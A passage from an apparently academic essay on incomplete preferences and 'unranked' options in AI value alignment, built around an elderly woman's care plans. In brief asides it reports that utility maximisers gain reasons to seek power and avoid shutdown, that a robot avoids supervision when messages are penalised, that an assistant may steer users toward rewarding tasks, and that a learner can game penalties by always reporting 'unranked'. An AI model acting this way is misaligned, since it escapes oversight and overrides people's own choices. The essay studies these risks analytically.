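| Average 0, best option 1 | −0.69 | −0.18 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Average 0, standard deviation 1 | −0.93 | −0.02 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

All three rules put B above A because A+ is on the list. A+ widens the spread of values for the 0.6 function, so the rules shrink that function more than the other. If B+ replaced A+, the rules would put A above B. A designer could instead normalise over every possible plan from (0, 0) to (10, 10), which makes A and B tie, but the designer would then have to decide which plans count as possible.

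The rules can also give different results. Suppose one function ranks a plan above nine others that tie, and a second function ranks the same plan below those nine. If each function is scaled to run from 0 to 1, all ten plans have a sum of 1. If each is scaled to have an average of 0 and a maximum of 1, the sum is −8 for the first plan and 0.89 for each of the others. Armstrong defends the second result in *Toy model piece #2*, arguing that although the second function has more influence, following it rules out only one plan, whereas following the first rules out nine. But the number of options that remain has no clear connection to how much each consideration matters to the person.

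The same problem arises between people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's utilities by their intensity and adding them. He notes, among other difficulties, that many people have preferences about how others behave. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) uses a partial ranking to represent approximate comparisons of well-being, a middle course between assuming precise comparisons and ruling out all comparisons.

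An approximate scale for comparing the daughter's and son's values could complete part of the family's ranking. Suppose the daughter uses a weight of 0.4 and the son 0.6, and a point of value to the son counts for between half and twice as much as a point to the daughter. This narrows the equivalent weight to between about 0.47 and 0.53. Plan A now ranks above plan D (5.2, 5.2), although the daughter prefers D. But A and B remain unranked, because the sum is higher for A only if the son's points count for more than the daughter's.

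*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that making such options technically commensurable requires deliberation about values, which is political when the people involved differ in interests and power. In the family, multiplying the son's function by 10 gives him the decision. Besides breaking the deadlock, the resulting function would choose even a poorer version of A, at (7, 3), over B, although the daughter strongly prefers B.

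### Averaging as a response to ignorance

A learner may average several functions because it does not know which one is correct. For example, in assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward function without knowing what it is. The robot assigns a probability to each possible function, updates these probabilities as it observes the person, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

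Suppose the woman has one true weight, and the robot assigns 60% probability to 0.4 and 40% to 0.6. Plan A then has an expected value of 5.4 and plan B has 5.6, so the robot should choose B. The probabilities have a clear meaning, and evidence can correct them.

If the woman accepts both weights, neither is the true one, so it is unclear what the probabilities measure. *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight* similarly distinguishes incomplete preferences from incomplete information about a true ranking. Averaging is appropriate only when there is a true ranking and the information about it is incomplete.

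More data can make the confusion worse. If the woman's acceptable weights lead her to choose A and B equally often, then with enough answers a robot using the Bradley–Terry model will become almost certain that her one true weight is 0.5.

Averaging does not remove the scaling problem, even if the robot simply doesn't know the right weight. If its utility function for weight 0.6 is multiplied by ten, the expected values become 27 for A and 23.6 for B, and the robot switches to A. The formula in the care example avoids this by giving a plan with equal scores the same value at every weight, but a designer who uses it has assumed that the utility functions share a common scale.

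### Eckersley's argument from impossibility theorems

Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a strict objective function. His argument starts from theorems in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he explains that several plausible principles together imply a cycle of possible worlds in which each world must be better than the next. No objective function can satisfy all of these principles.

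A simplified case has three worlds:

- The first contains a small population with excellent lives.
- The second contains the same people, slightly better off, and a vast number of others whose lives are barely worth living.
- The third contains as many people as the second, with equal lives and slightly more well-being in total, but all their lives are barely worth living.

The second world seems better than the first, because it benefits everyone in the first and adds only lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, because it has more well-being and more equality. But the first seems better than the third.

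Eckersley converts such results into "uncertainty theorems", which set a minimum amount of uncertainty that an objective must have to avoid the contradiction. He represents this uncertainty as either a partial ranking or a probability distribution over complete rankings. For the three worlds, a partial ranking must leave at least two of the three pairs unranked, because if it left out only one comparison, the other two would imply its opposite by transitivity. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so under any probability distribution, at least one judgement has a probability of a third or more of being violated.

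The theorems show that the principles conflict, but not that a gap in the ranking is the right response. Someone could reject a principle and accept, for example, that the third world is better than the first. A partial ranking does not satisfy all the principles either, since it omits some of the judgements they require. And if each complete ranking in the distribution comes with a utility function on a common scale, a system can average the functions and get a single objective again. Eckersley's argument is therefore stronger against certainty about an objective than for incomplete values. It also has little bearing on the care plans, because the woman's judgements contain no cycle.

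### Completeness within a task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. They cite the replies to money-pump arguments, as well as Camara's result that, for a large class of utility functions, no tractable method of choosing both satisfies the rationality axioms and maximises the function.

They give two reasons for building systems with incomplete preferences. The first is faithfulness to people's values, since a system with a complete ranking might steer people towards particular careers or forms of society before they had formed a preference. In the care example, a system that used a weight of 0.58 would steer every family with the woman's values towards A rather than B. The second is safety, because maximising many kinds of utility function gives a system reasons to seek power and avoid shutdown.

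Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose keeping preferences complete within a single task, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. If a designer did this with a reward that depends on the user's current instruction, a system that adds up rewards over time would prefer some instructions to others. If it earned 6 points an hour for comparing care plans and 5 for filling in forms, it would have a reason to keep the family comparing plans. They suggest that the system should instead rank two courses of events only if they contain the same tasks at the same times. It would then have no preference about which tasks people give it. They admit that it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

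These gaps are a design feature and need not match any gap in a person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to represent gaps in people's values, including giving each option an interval of utilities. But intervals cannot represent the woman's ranking of A, A+, B and B+. And a care assistant with complete preferences within each task would still have to rank A against B when the family asked for a recommendation.

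### Norms for roles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. But these norms can leave options unranked too.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen, although Li uses it to argue for norms that fit their context. Nurses may concentrate on holistic care and physicians on diagnosis and treatment, but both follow principles that include respecting autonomy and avoiding harm. For the elderly woman, autonomy favours plan A and avoiding harm favours plan B, so neither profession's principles settle the choice. A more specific norm could, such as one that excludes any plan with a safety score below 4. But someone would have to justify that threshold, just as a designer has to justify a weight.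 Li adds that negotiated norms depend on a society's capacity to negotiate them, and could worsen existing inequalities.

Much of the field still reduces values to preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, building on the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Most of the papers do not define values, and many reduce alignment to maximising utility. The McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, the announcement of a lecture in August 2026, criticises existing methods for assuming that a system faced with A and B must select A, select B or choose arbitrarily.

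A completed ranking can make an arbitrary choice look like a considered one. With a weight of 0.58, the family would see a score of 5.9 for plan A and 5.1 for plan B. They couldn't tell from the scores alone that the difference came from the designer's choice of scale.

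## When a learner should report that options are unranked

A learner that keeps a partial ranking can report to a family that plans A and B are unranked, instead of showing them two scores that differ only because of a designer's choice of scale. Consulting the family about every close choice would take up too much of their time, but if the learner never consults them, it will make choices they may have wanted to make themselves.

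### Five possible reports

After comparing A with B, a learner can report that A is better, that B is better, that they are equally good, that they are unranked, or that it does not yet know. The last report is about the learner's evidence, and the other four are about the woman's values. The reports also have different implications for A+, the slightly better version of A.

| Report | What the family can do | What follows for A+ and B |
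|---|---|---|
| A is better | Choose A | A+ is better |
| B is better | Choose B | Nothing |
| Equally good | Choose either | A+ is better |
| Unranked | Decide, or let someone else pick | A+ is better or still unranked |
| Not yet known | Look for more evidence | Nothing |

If the learner reports "unranked" when it only lacks evidence, the family may stop looking too early. They will look for an answer that does not exist if it reports a lack of evidence when the options really are unranked.

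### A rule based on costs

The learner's next step depends on how likely each possibility is and how much each mistake would cost. Suppose its evidence gives a probability of 0.5 to "A is better", 0.1 to "B is better" and 0.4 to "unranked". Choosing the worse plan costs 10, settling an unranked choice on the woman's behalf costs 4, and asking her costs 2. These figures are illustrative. The expected cost of choosing A is

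0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6.

Choosing B would result in a loss of 6.6, so asking has the smallest loss. The learner should still tell her that it doesn't yet know how the plans compare, because it gives "unranked" a probability of only 0.4.

If settling an unranked choice incurs a loss of only 1, choosing A has an expected loss of 1.4 and the learner should act without asking. It should no longer do so when the loss from settling is 2.5.

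This calculation assumes that asking always leads to the right choice. If the woman picks the worse plan one time in ten when one plan is better, the expected loss from asking rises by 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. That brings it to 2.6, the same as for choosing A.

Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much is at stake. Under the cost rule, the stakes matter too. The structure of the choice determines whether the plans are unranked, but a learner that is certain they are unranked should still pick one itself if settling the choice costs 1 and asking costs 2.

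### What settling a choice costs

Accounts of unranked options differ on how bad it is to settle a choice for someone else. Chang objects to an arbitrary choice only if the options are on a par. A designer who agrees with her might set the penalty at 4 for parity and 1 for incomparability or vagueness. The lower penalty is still above zero because the woman may mind that nobody consulted her, even when a coin toss would have been acceptable.

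Broome's vagueness account makes even the low figure debatable. B is better than A at every weight below 0.5, so it is indeterminate whether a learner that picks A has picked the worse plan. Chang would let the learner sharpen "better" in any way. One could object that the woman should choose the sharpening, because it will determine where she lives.

If epistemicists are right, options that seem unranked are in fact ranked, so the 0.4 that the learner gave to "unranked" should be divided between the other two possibilities. An even split raises "A is better" to 0.7 and "B is better" to 0.3, which gives choosing A an expected loss of 3. Asking has a lower expected loss, 2, if the woman can discover the ranking. If she can only guess in the cases that seemed unranked, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the learner should choose A.

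| Account | Cost of choosing A | Cost of asking | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, settling costs 4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | Ask |
| Incomparability or vagueness, settling costs 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Choose A |
| Hidden ranking that she can discover | 3.0 | 2.0 | Ask |
| Hidden ranking that she can only guess | 3.0 | 4.0 | Choose A |

The designer may also doubt that any single figure for the loss from settling is correct. The rule puts the woman's interest in making her own choices on the same scale as her interest in a good plan, and these values have no obvious common measure. If every figure from 1 to 4 is acceptable, the loss from choosing A is between 1.4 and 2.6, while the loss from asking is 2. Acting and asking are then unranked too, and the designer has to choose a default because the rule does not supply one.

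### Handing hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines that recognise hard choices, by which she means choices between options on a par. She doubts that anyone could restrict machines to giving advice, because algorithms already decide what news people read and who qualifies for a mortgage. People already take part in some automated decisions, such as by launching or stopping an autonomous weapon or setting the weights in a formula. Chang's machines would involve a person whenever they found that options were on a par. In a passage quoted by Wang, she writes that the machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

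When Cherwell interviewed Chang in 2026, the interviewer objected that a machine unable to recognise parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. These choices need not be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. She expects teaching machines to recognise parity to be expensive, but thinks it is necessary. She argues that if machines could answer only "better" or "worse", designers would add "equally good" whatever it cost.

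The comparison with parents is a good reason to take seriously the harm of settling even small choices for someone, because the effects build up over a lifetime. But this reason doesn't depend on the options being on a par. A child whose possible careers were incomparable, or who had a favourite but had not yet discovered it, would lose just as much.

Another argument does depend on Chang's theory. According to the write-up by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, she holds that what people do in hard choices determines their later values. Suppose a learner correctly predicts that the woman would commit to living at home, and so chooses A for her. The learner has then acted on a commitment she never made, and her values may not develop as predicted.

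Chang cites a forerunner of her proposal, Bryce Goodman's *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which argues from her theory of parity that AI cannot resolve hard choices and should not try. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such systems. One requires the algorithm's probability estimates to be accurate for both sexes, while others require balanced average scores. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these conditions generally conflict. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, that only people can commit to one, and that delegating such a choice to AI would be "unconscionable".

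A designer has to give something up because the conditions conflict, but the definitions may not be on a par, since one could still be better overall for a particular job. The example also concerns a choice that people make once, when they design the system, so it gives no reason to interrupt the algorithm each time it assesses a candidate.

Goodman also sees no obvious way to predict when hard choices will arise, which is an obstacle to handing them over. He grants that the standard utility model could still serve for other choices if designers could reliably separate out the hard ones. Parity depends on how the options compare, not on their subject or importance, so a list of sensitive topics would miss many cases. A machine would need evidence about the particular options, such as whether a small improvement to one of them settles the choice.

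### A theorem about deferring

Benavoli and colleagues study when a robot should leave a decision to a person. The robot proposes a new plan and can carry it out at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then accepts the new plan or keeps the present one. As in other assistance games, the robot's payoff is the person's own utility.

In the first case, the person has a single utility function. If she never makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain about her utilities, deferring is always optimal, because she will pick the better plan. If she makes mistakes and the robot already knows her utilities, deferring is never optimal, because the robot would pick the better plan and she might not. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that used only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred.

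Forced choices make a rational woman with two utility functions look as though she makes random mistakes. A robot that ignores its own uncertainty will then never defer to her.

In Proposition 5, if she can report that plans are incomparable, the robot instead compares payoffs on all her utility functions. One action dominates another if it is better by that comparison.

| | Robot knows her utility functions | Robot is uncertain about them |
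|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Deferring is never dominated | Deferring is never dominated |
| She makes mistakes | Deferring is always dominated | It depends on the case |

The result assumes that the robot's only aim is to serve her utilities, that her mistakes are random errors on each utility function, that asking has no downside, and that she keeps the current plan unless the new one is better. Benavoli and colleagues add that the result applies where one action is strictly better than another, and that in all other cases the robot stays undecided and takes no action.

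This restriction leaves out the choice between A and B. Suppose the woman lives under plan B and the robot proposes A. If it defers, she keeps B, which is worth 6.0 at a weight of 0.4 and 5.0 at 0.6. If it moves her to A, she gets 5.0 and 6.0 at those weights. Neither action dominates the other, so the payoffs do not rule out moving her without asking. The separate rule that an undecided robot does nothing prevents the move, and that rule favours whichever plan she has now.

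An uncertain robot that averages its payoffs may not defer even when the woman makes no mistakes. Suppose she lives under plan D, worth 5.2 at both weights. The robot proposes a new home, whose values to her it considers equally likely to match those of A or those of B. She would keep D in either case, because neither A nor B is better than D. But the new home has an expected value of 5.5 at both weights, so the robot moves her even though it is certain she would refuse. The example combines the default in favour of the present plan with the preference for the coin toss over D that violates Negative Dominance.

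The case that Proposition 5 leaves open is also the most realistic, since people make mistakes and learners have limited data. Suppose the woman has one utility function, and the new plan is 2 points better than the present one with a probability of 0.6 and 2 points worse otherwise. Acting gains 0.4 points on average. Deferring gains 1.2 if she never errs and 1.2 − 2e if she errs with probability e, so it is better than acting only if she errs less than 40% of the time. If asking takes away half a point, she has to err less than 15% of the time.

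Benavoli and colleagues find that a robot that is certain of a person's utilities always avoids her supervision if sending messages lowers its payoff, even if she never errs. They advise a person who wants to keep her supervisory role not to penalise messages. A designer can remove the penalty, but the robot's questions will still take up the person's time.

### What is lost without a report

Wang describes three problems for agents that never recognise unranked options. He calls the first the blockage problem. It can arise when ethics experts agree on all the relevant values, are certain that several ways of weighting them are permissible, and agree that certain options are unranked. An agent with one fixed set of weights will rank those options anyway, so it cannot match the experts' values, even though the experts are neither uncertain nor divided. Wang exempts a few moral theories, such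 as pure utilitarianism, that supposedly leave no options unranked.

The untrustworthiness problem concerns how people react to an agent that finds no choice hard. Wang expects them to be suspicious of it, just as we would think something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had easily formed a preference between staying with his mother and joining the Free French.

The third is the unreliability problem, that records of people's choices do not show which ones express a preference.

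Blockage is the most serious of the three, but a learner could avoid it by storing a set of weights, even if it never reported a gap. The argument from trust is weaker. Wang himself observes that people have long relied on ordinary computer programs that cannot recognise unranked options. A language model can also output "this choice is hard" without having found a gap, so such statements could create unwarranted trust.

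Reporting that options seem unranked can make later inferences from a person's choices more reliable. If a learner tells the woman, before she chooses, that A and B seem unranked, it can store that warning with her choice. A later learner could then avoid treating her choice of A as clear evidence that she ranks it above B.

### Speed, volume and labels

Asking is not always practical. The planning software in a self-driving car chooses a path many times during a journey, usually by combining safety, comfort and progress into one score. Engineers set the weights by testing them in various situations, and according to Wang nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement. But handing every unranked choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause accidents. Wang thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and of some medical and military uses.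 He recommends concentrating on agents whose choices are neither very frequent nor very fast.

A learner can ask fewer questions by asking people to choose a policy instead of asking about each case. In the study of liver allocation that Wang discusses, every candidate policy ranks patients by a fixed formula, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers left the choice among the best policies to the policy community. Once people have chosen a formula, it can rank patients without further consultation. Because that one choice settles every unranked case, the people who make it need to see how the formula would treat particular patients.

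Wang also doubts that ordinary people could use the label "unranked" reliably, and objects that a small group of experts would be unrepresentative. These are bigger obstacles to collecting data than to reporting results. The family can understand without the word "unranked" that A is better if independence matters more to the woman, that B is better if safety does, and that her answers so far are consistent with either priority.

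### Whether a machine could resolve the choice itself

If nobody has time to answer and an arbitrary choice seems wrong, a machine might have to settle the matter another way. Wang argues that current systems cannot resolve hard choices, which he calls the Resolution Problem. In his sense, an agent resolves a hard choice by forming a preference through deliberation where it had none, so picking at random or by a single weighted score does not count. People can resolve hard choices by reconsidering their aims. Some AI systems can modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but Wang points out that they do so within frameworks that people designed for human purposes.

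Wang is undecided about whether to build machines that could resolve hard choices by changing their own objectives. Such machines might adopt objectives that conflict with ours, their decisions would be harder to explain, and people may want to reserve some trade-offs for themselves. But if it ever makes sense to hold an AI agent accountable for a hard choice, he thinks the agent would have to have resolved the choice instead of picking at random.

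If Chang is right, even a machine that overcame the Resolution Problem would do little for the woman in the care example. The machine could come to prefer A by revising its own aims, but the choice concerns her life, and her commitment was missing. The machine's new preference would not reduce what she loses if it settles the choice for her. The ability to form such a preference would matter more where the machine acts in a role of its own, such as allocating a shared budget.

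Legal work is a more promising setting for reports because it often allows time to consult someone. McCay, summarising his 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, argues that conflicts such as justice against efficiency, or rights against risk, could slow the automation of legal work without stopping it entirely. He suggests that AI models may need to recognise when they face incommensurable values, especially when the stakes are high. The argument is plausible for cases whose outcome depends on such a conflict, but the size of the slowdown depends on how common those cases are. A human judge who receives such a case may also find the options unranked, and would then contribute the authority to decide but not necessarily a better answer.

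### Reporting "unranked" too often

A learner can avoid difficult questions by calling too many options unranked. For example, a learner that treats every trade-off as a gap would wrongly report that plan A and the badly run residential home are unranked. Wang's more extreme example is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option offers something the other lacks, but nobody should call the choice hard.

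Reporting options as unranked can also hide the learner's ignorance of a person's preferences. Before the woman has answered any questions, the learner has to allow every weight from 0 to 1, so it would leave far more pairs unranked than it will once her answers narrow the range. If it reported all these pairs as unranked, it would appear to respect her values only because it had not asked about them.

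If a designer penalises wrong rankings but never the answer "unranked", a learner can avoid every penalty by always giving that answer. One remedy is to penalise "unranked" too. In one version of their model, Benavoli and colleagues subtract a small penalty from the payoff when a person can't tell two acts apart and returns both. Suppose a designer similarly sets a penalty of 10 for a wrong ranking and 2 for "unranked". The learner will then rank two plans if its chance of error is below 20%.

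Even with that charge, the learner may report "unranked" when it simply doesn't know the ranking. With the probabilities used earlier, ranking A first has a 50% chance of error, so the learner would report "unranked" although it gives that possibility a probability of only 0.4. The designer also has to consider how the family will act on each report. Suppose that after "unranked" they pick either plan without further inquiry, for an average loss of 5 if one plan is better. After "not yet known" they investigate, which adds a loss of 1 and reveals any ranking that exists. "Unranked" is then the better report only if its probability is above 0.8.

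Too many reports can also make people careless. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof and Kaminski (2023) warn policymakers about adding a person to a process to make up for what an algorithm can't do. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and argue that the law rarely considers how people and machines affect each other when they work together. If the woman's daughter receives twenty requests a day, she may start to approve whichever plan is listed first. The order of the list then determines the plan, although the record shows that a person chose it.

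### Whether language models rank everything

Families may also consult a general language model that has learned nothing about the woman. If the model ranks every pair of outcomes, it may recommend A or B without reporting that her values leave them unranked.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. Larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers, and circular preferences fell below 1% for the largest.

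Decisiveness and completeness are different properties, though Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences, yet it would score lowest on this measure if it answered at random. An agent that cannot rank A and B would seem perfectly decisive if it always picked the plan with more independence when forced to choose. Because the models could not answer "equally good" or "unranked", a probability near 50% could reflect either indifference or the lack of a ranking.

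They also fitted the answers with a utility model that gives each outcome an average utility and its own amount of random variation, and they treated a good fit as evidence of coherent preferences. Such a model can fit some answers that come from a gap. In the earlier example of forced choices, the woman chose A over B 50% of the time, A+ over B 73% of the time and A+ over A every time. The model can reproduce all three figures almost exactly if A and B have the same average, A+ has a slightly higher one, and only B varies much. It no longer fits after adding B+, which scores (3, 9). B+ always beats B, so B's variation must be small compared with the improvement. But B+ beats A only 73% of the time, which requires A or B+ to vary a lot, and neither can, because A+ always beats A and B+ always beats B.

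Wang reviewed research on how language models choose and found no study that separated unranked options from equally good or uncertain ones. Studies that borrow methods from economics assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Others examine dilemmas or conflicts between principles, but options can still be ranked when two principles favour different ones. Wang also doubts that choice behaviour alone could ever separate these cases. He is too pessimistic about indifference. If slightly improving one option does not make the model prefer it, the model was not indifferent between the original options. But he is right that this test does not rule out uncertainty.

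McCay has proposed a kind of Turing test for how AI systems handle incommensurable values, and in a later post, *An incommensurability benchmark*, he asks what a good benchmark would be. A good test would use sets of four options like A, A+, B and B+, and allow ties and "unranked" as answers. It would also include clear cases, such as A against the badly run home, so that a model couldn't pass by calling every pair unranked. A model that ranked every pair would fail on A and B. This would be better than only comparing a model's answers with people's, which could reward the model for imitating how people talk about hard choices. The test would still need people whose rankings of the options had stayed stable after reflection, because otherwise a disagreement with the model could be the person's mistake.
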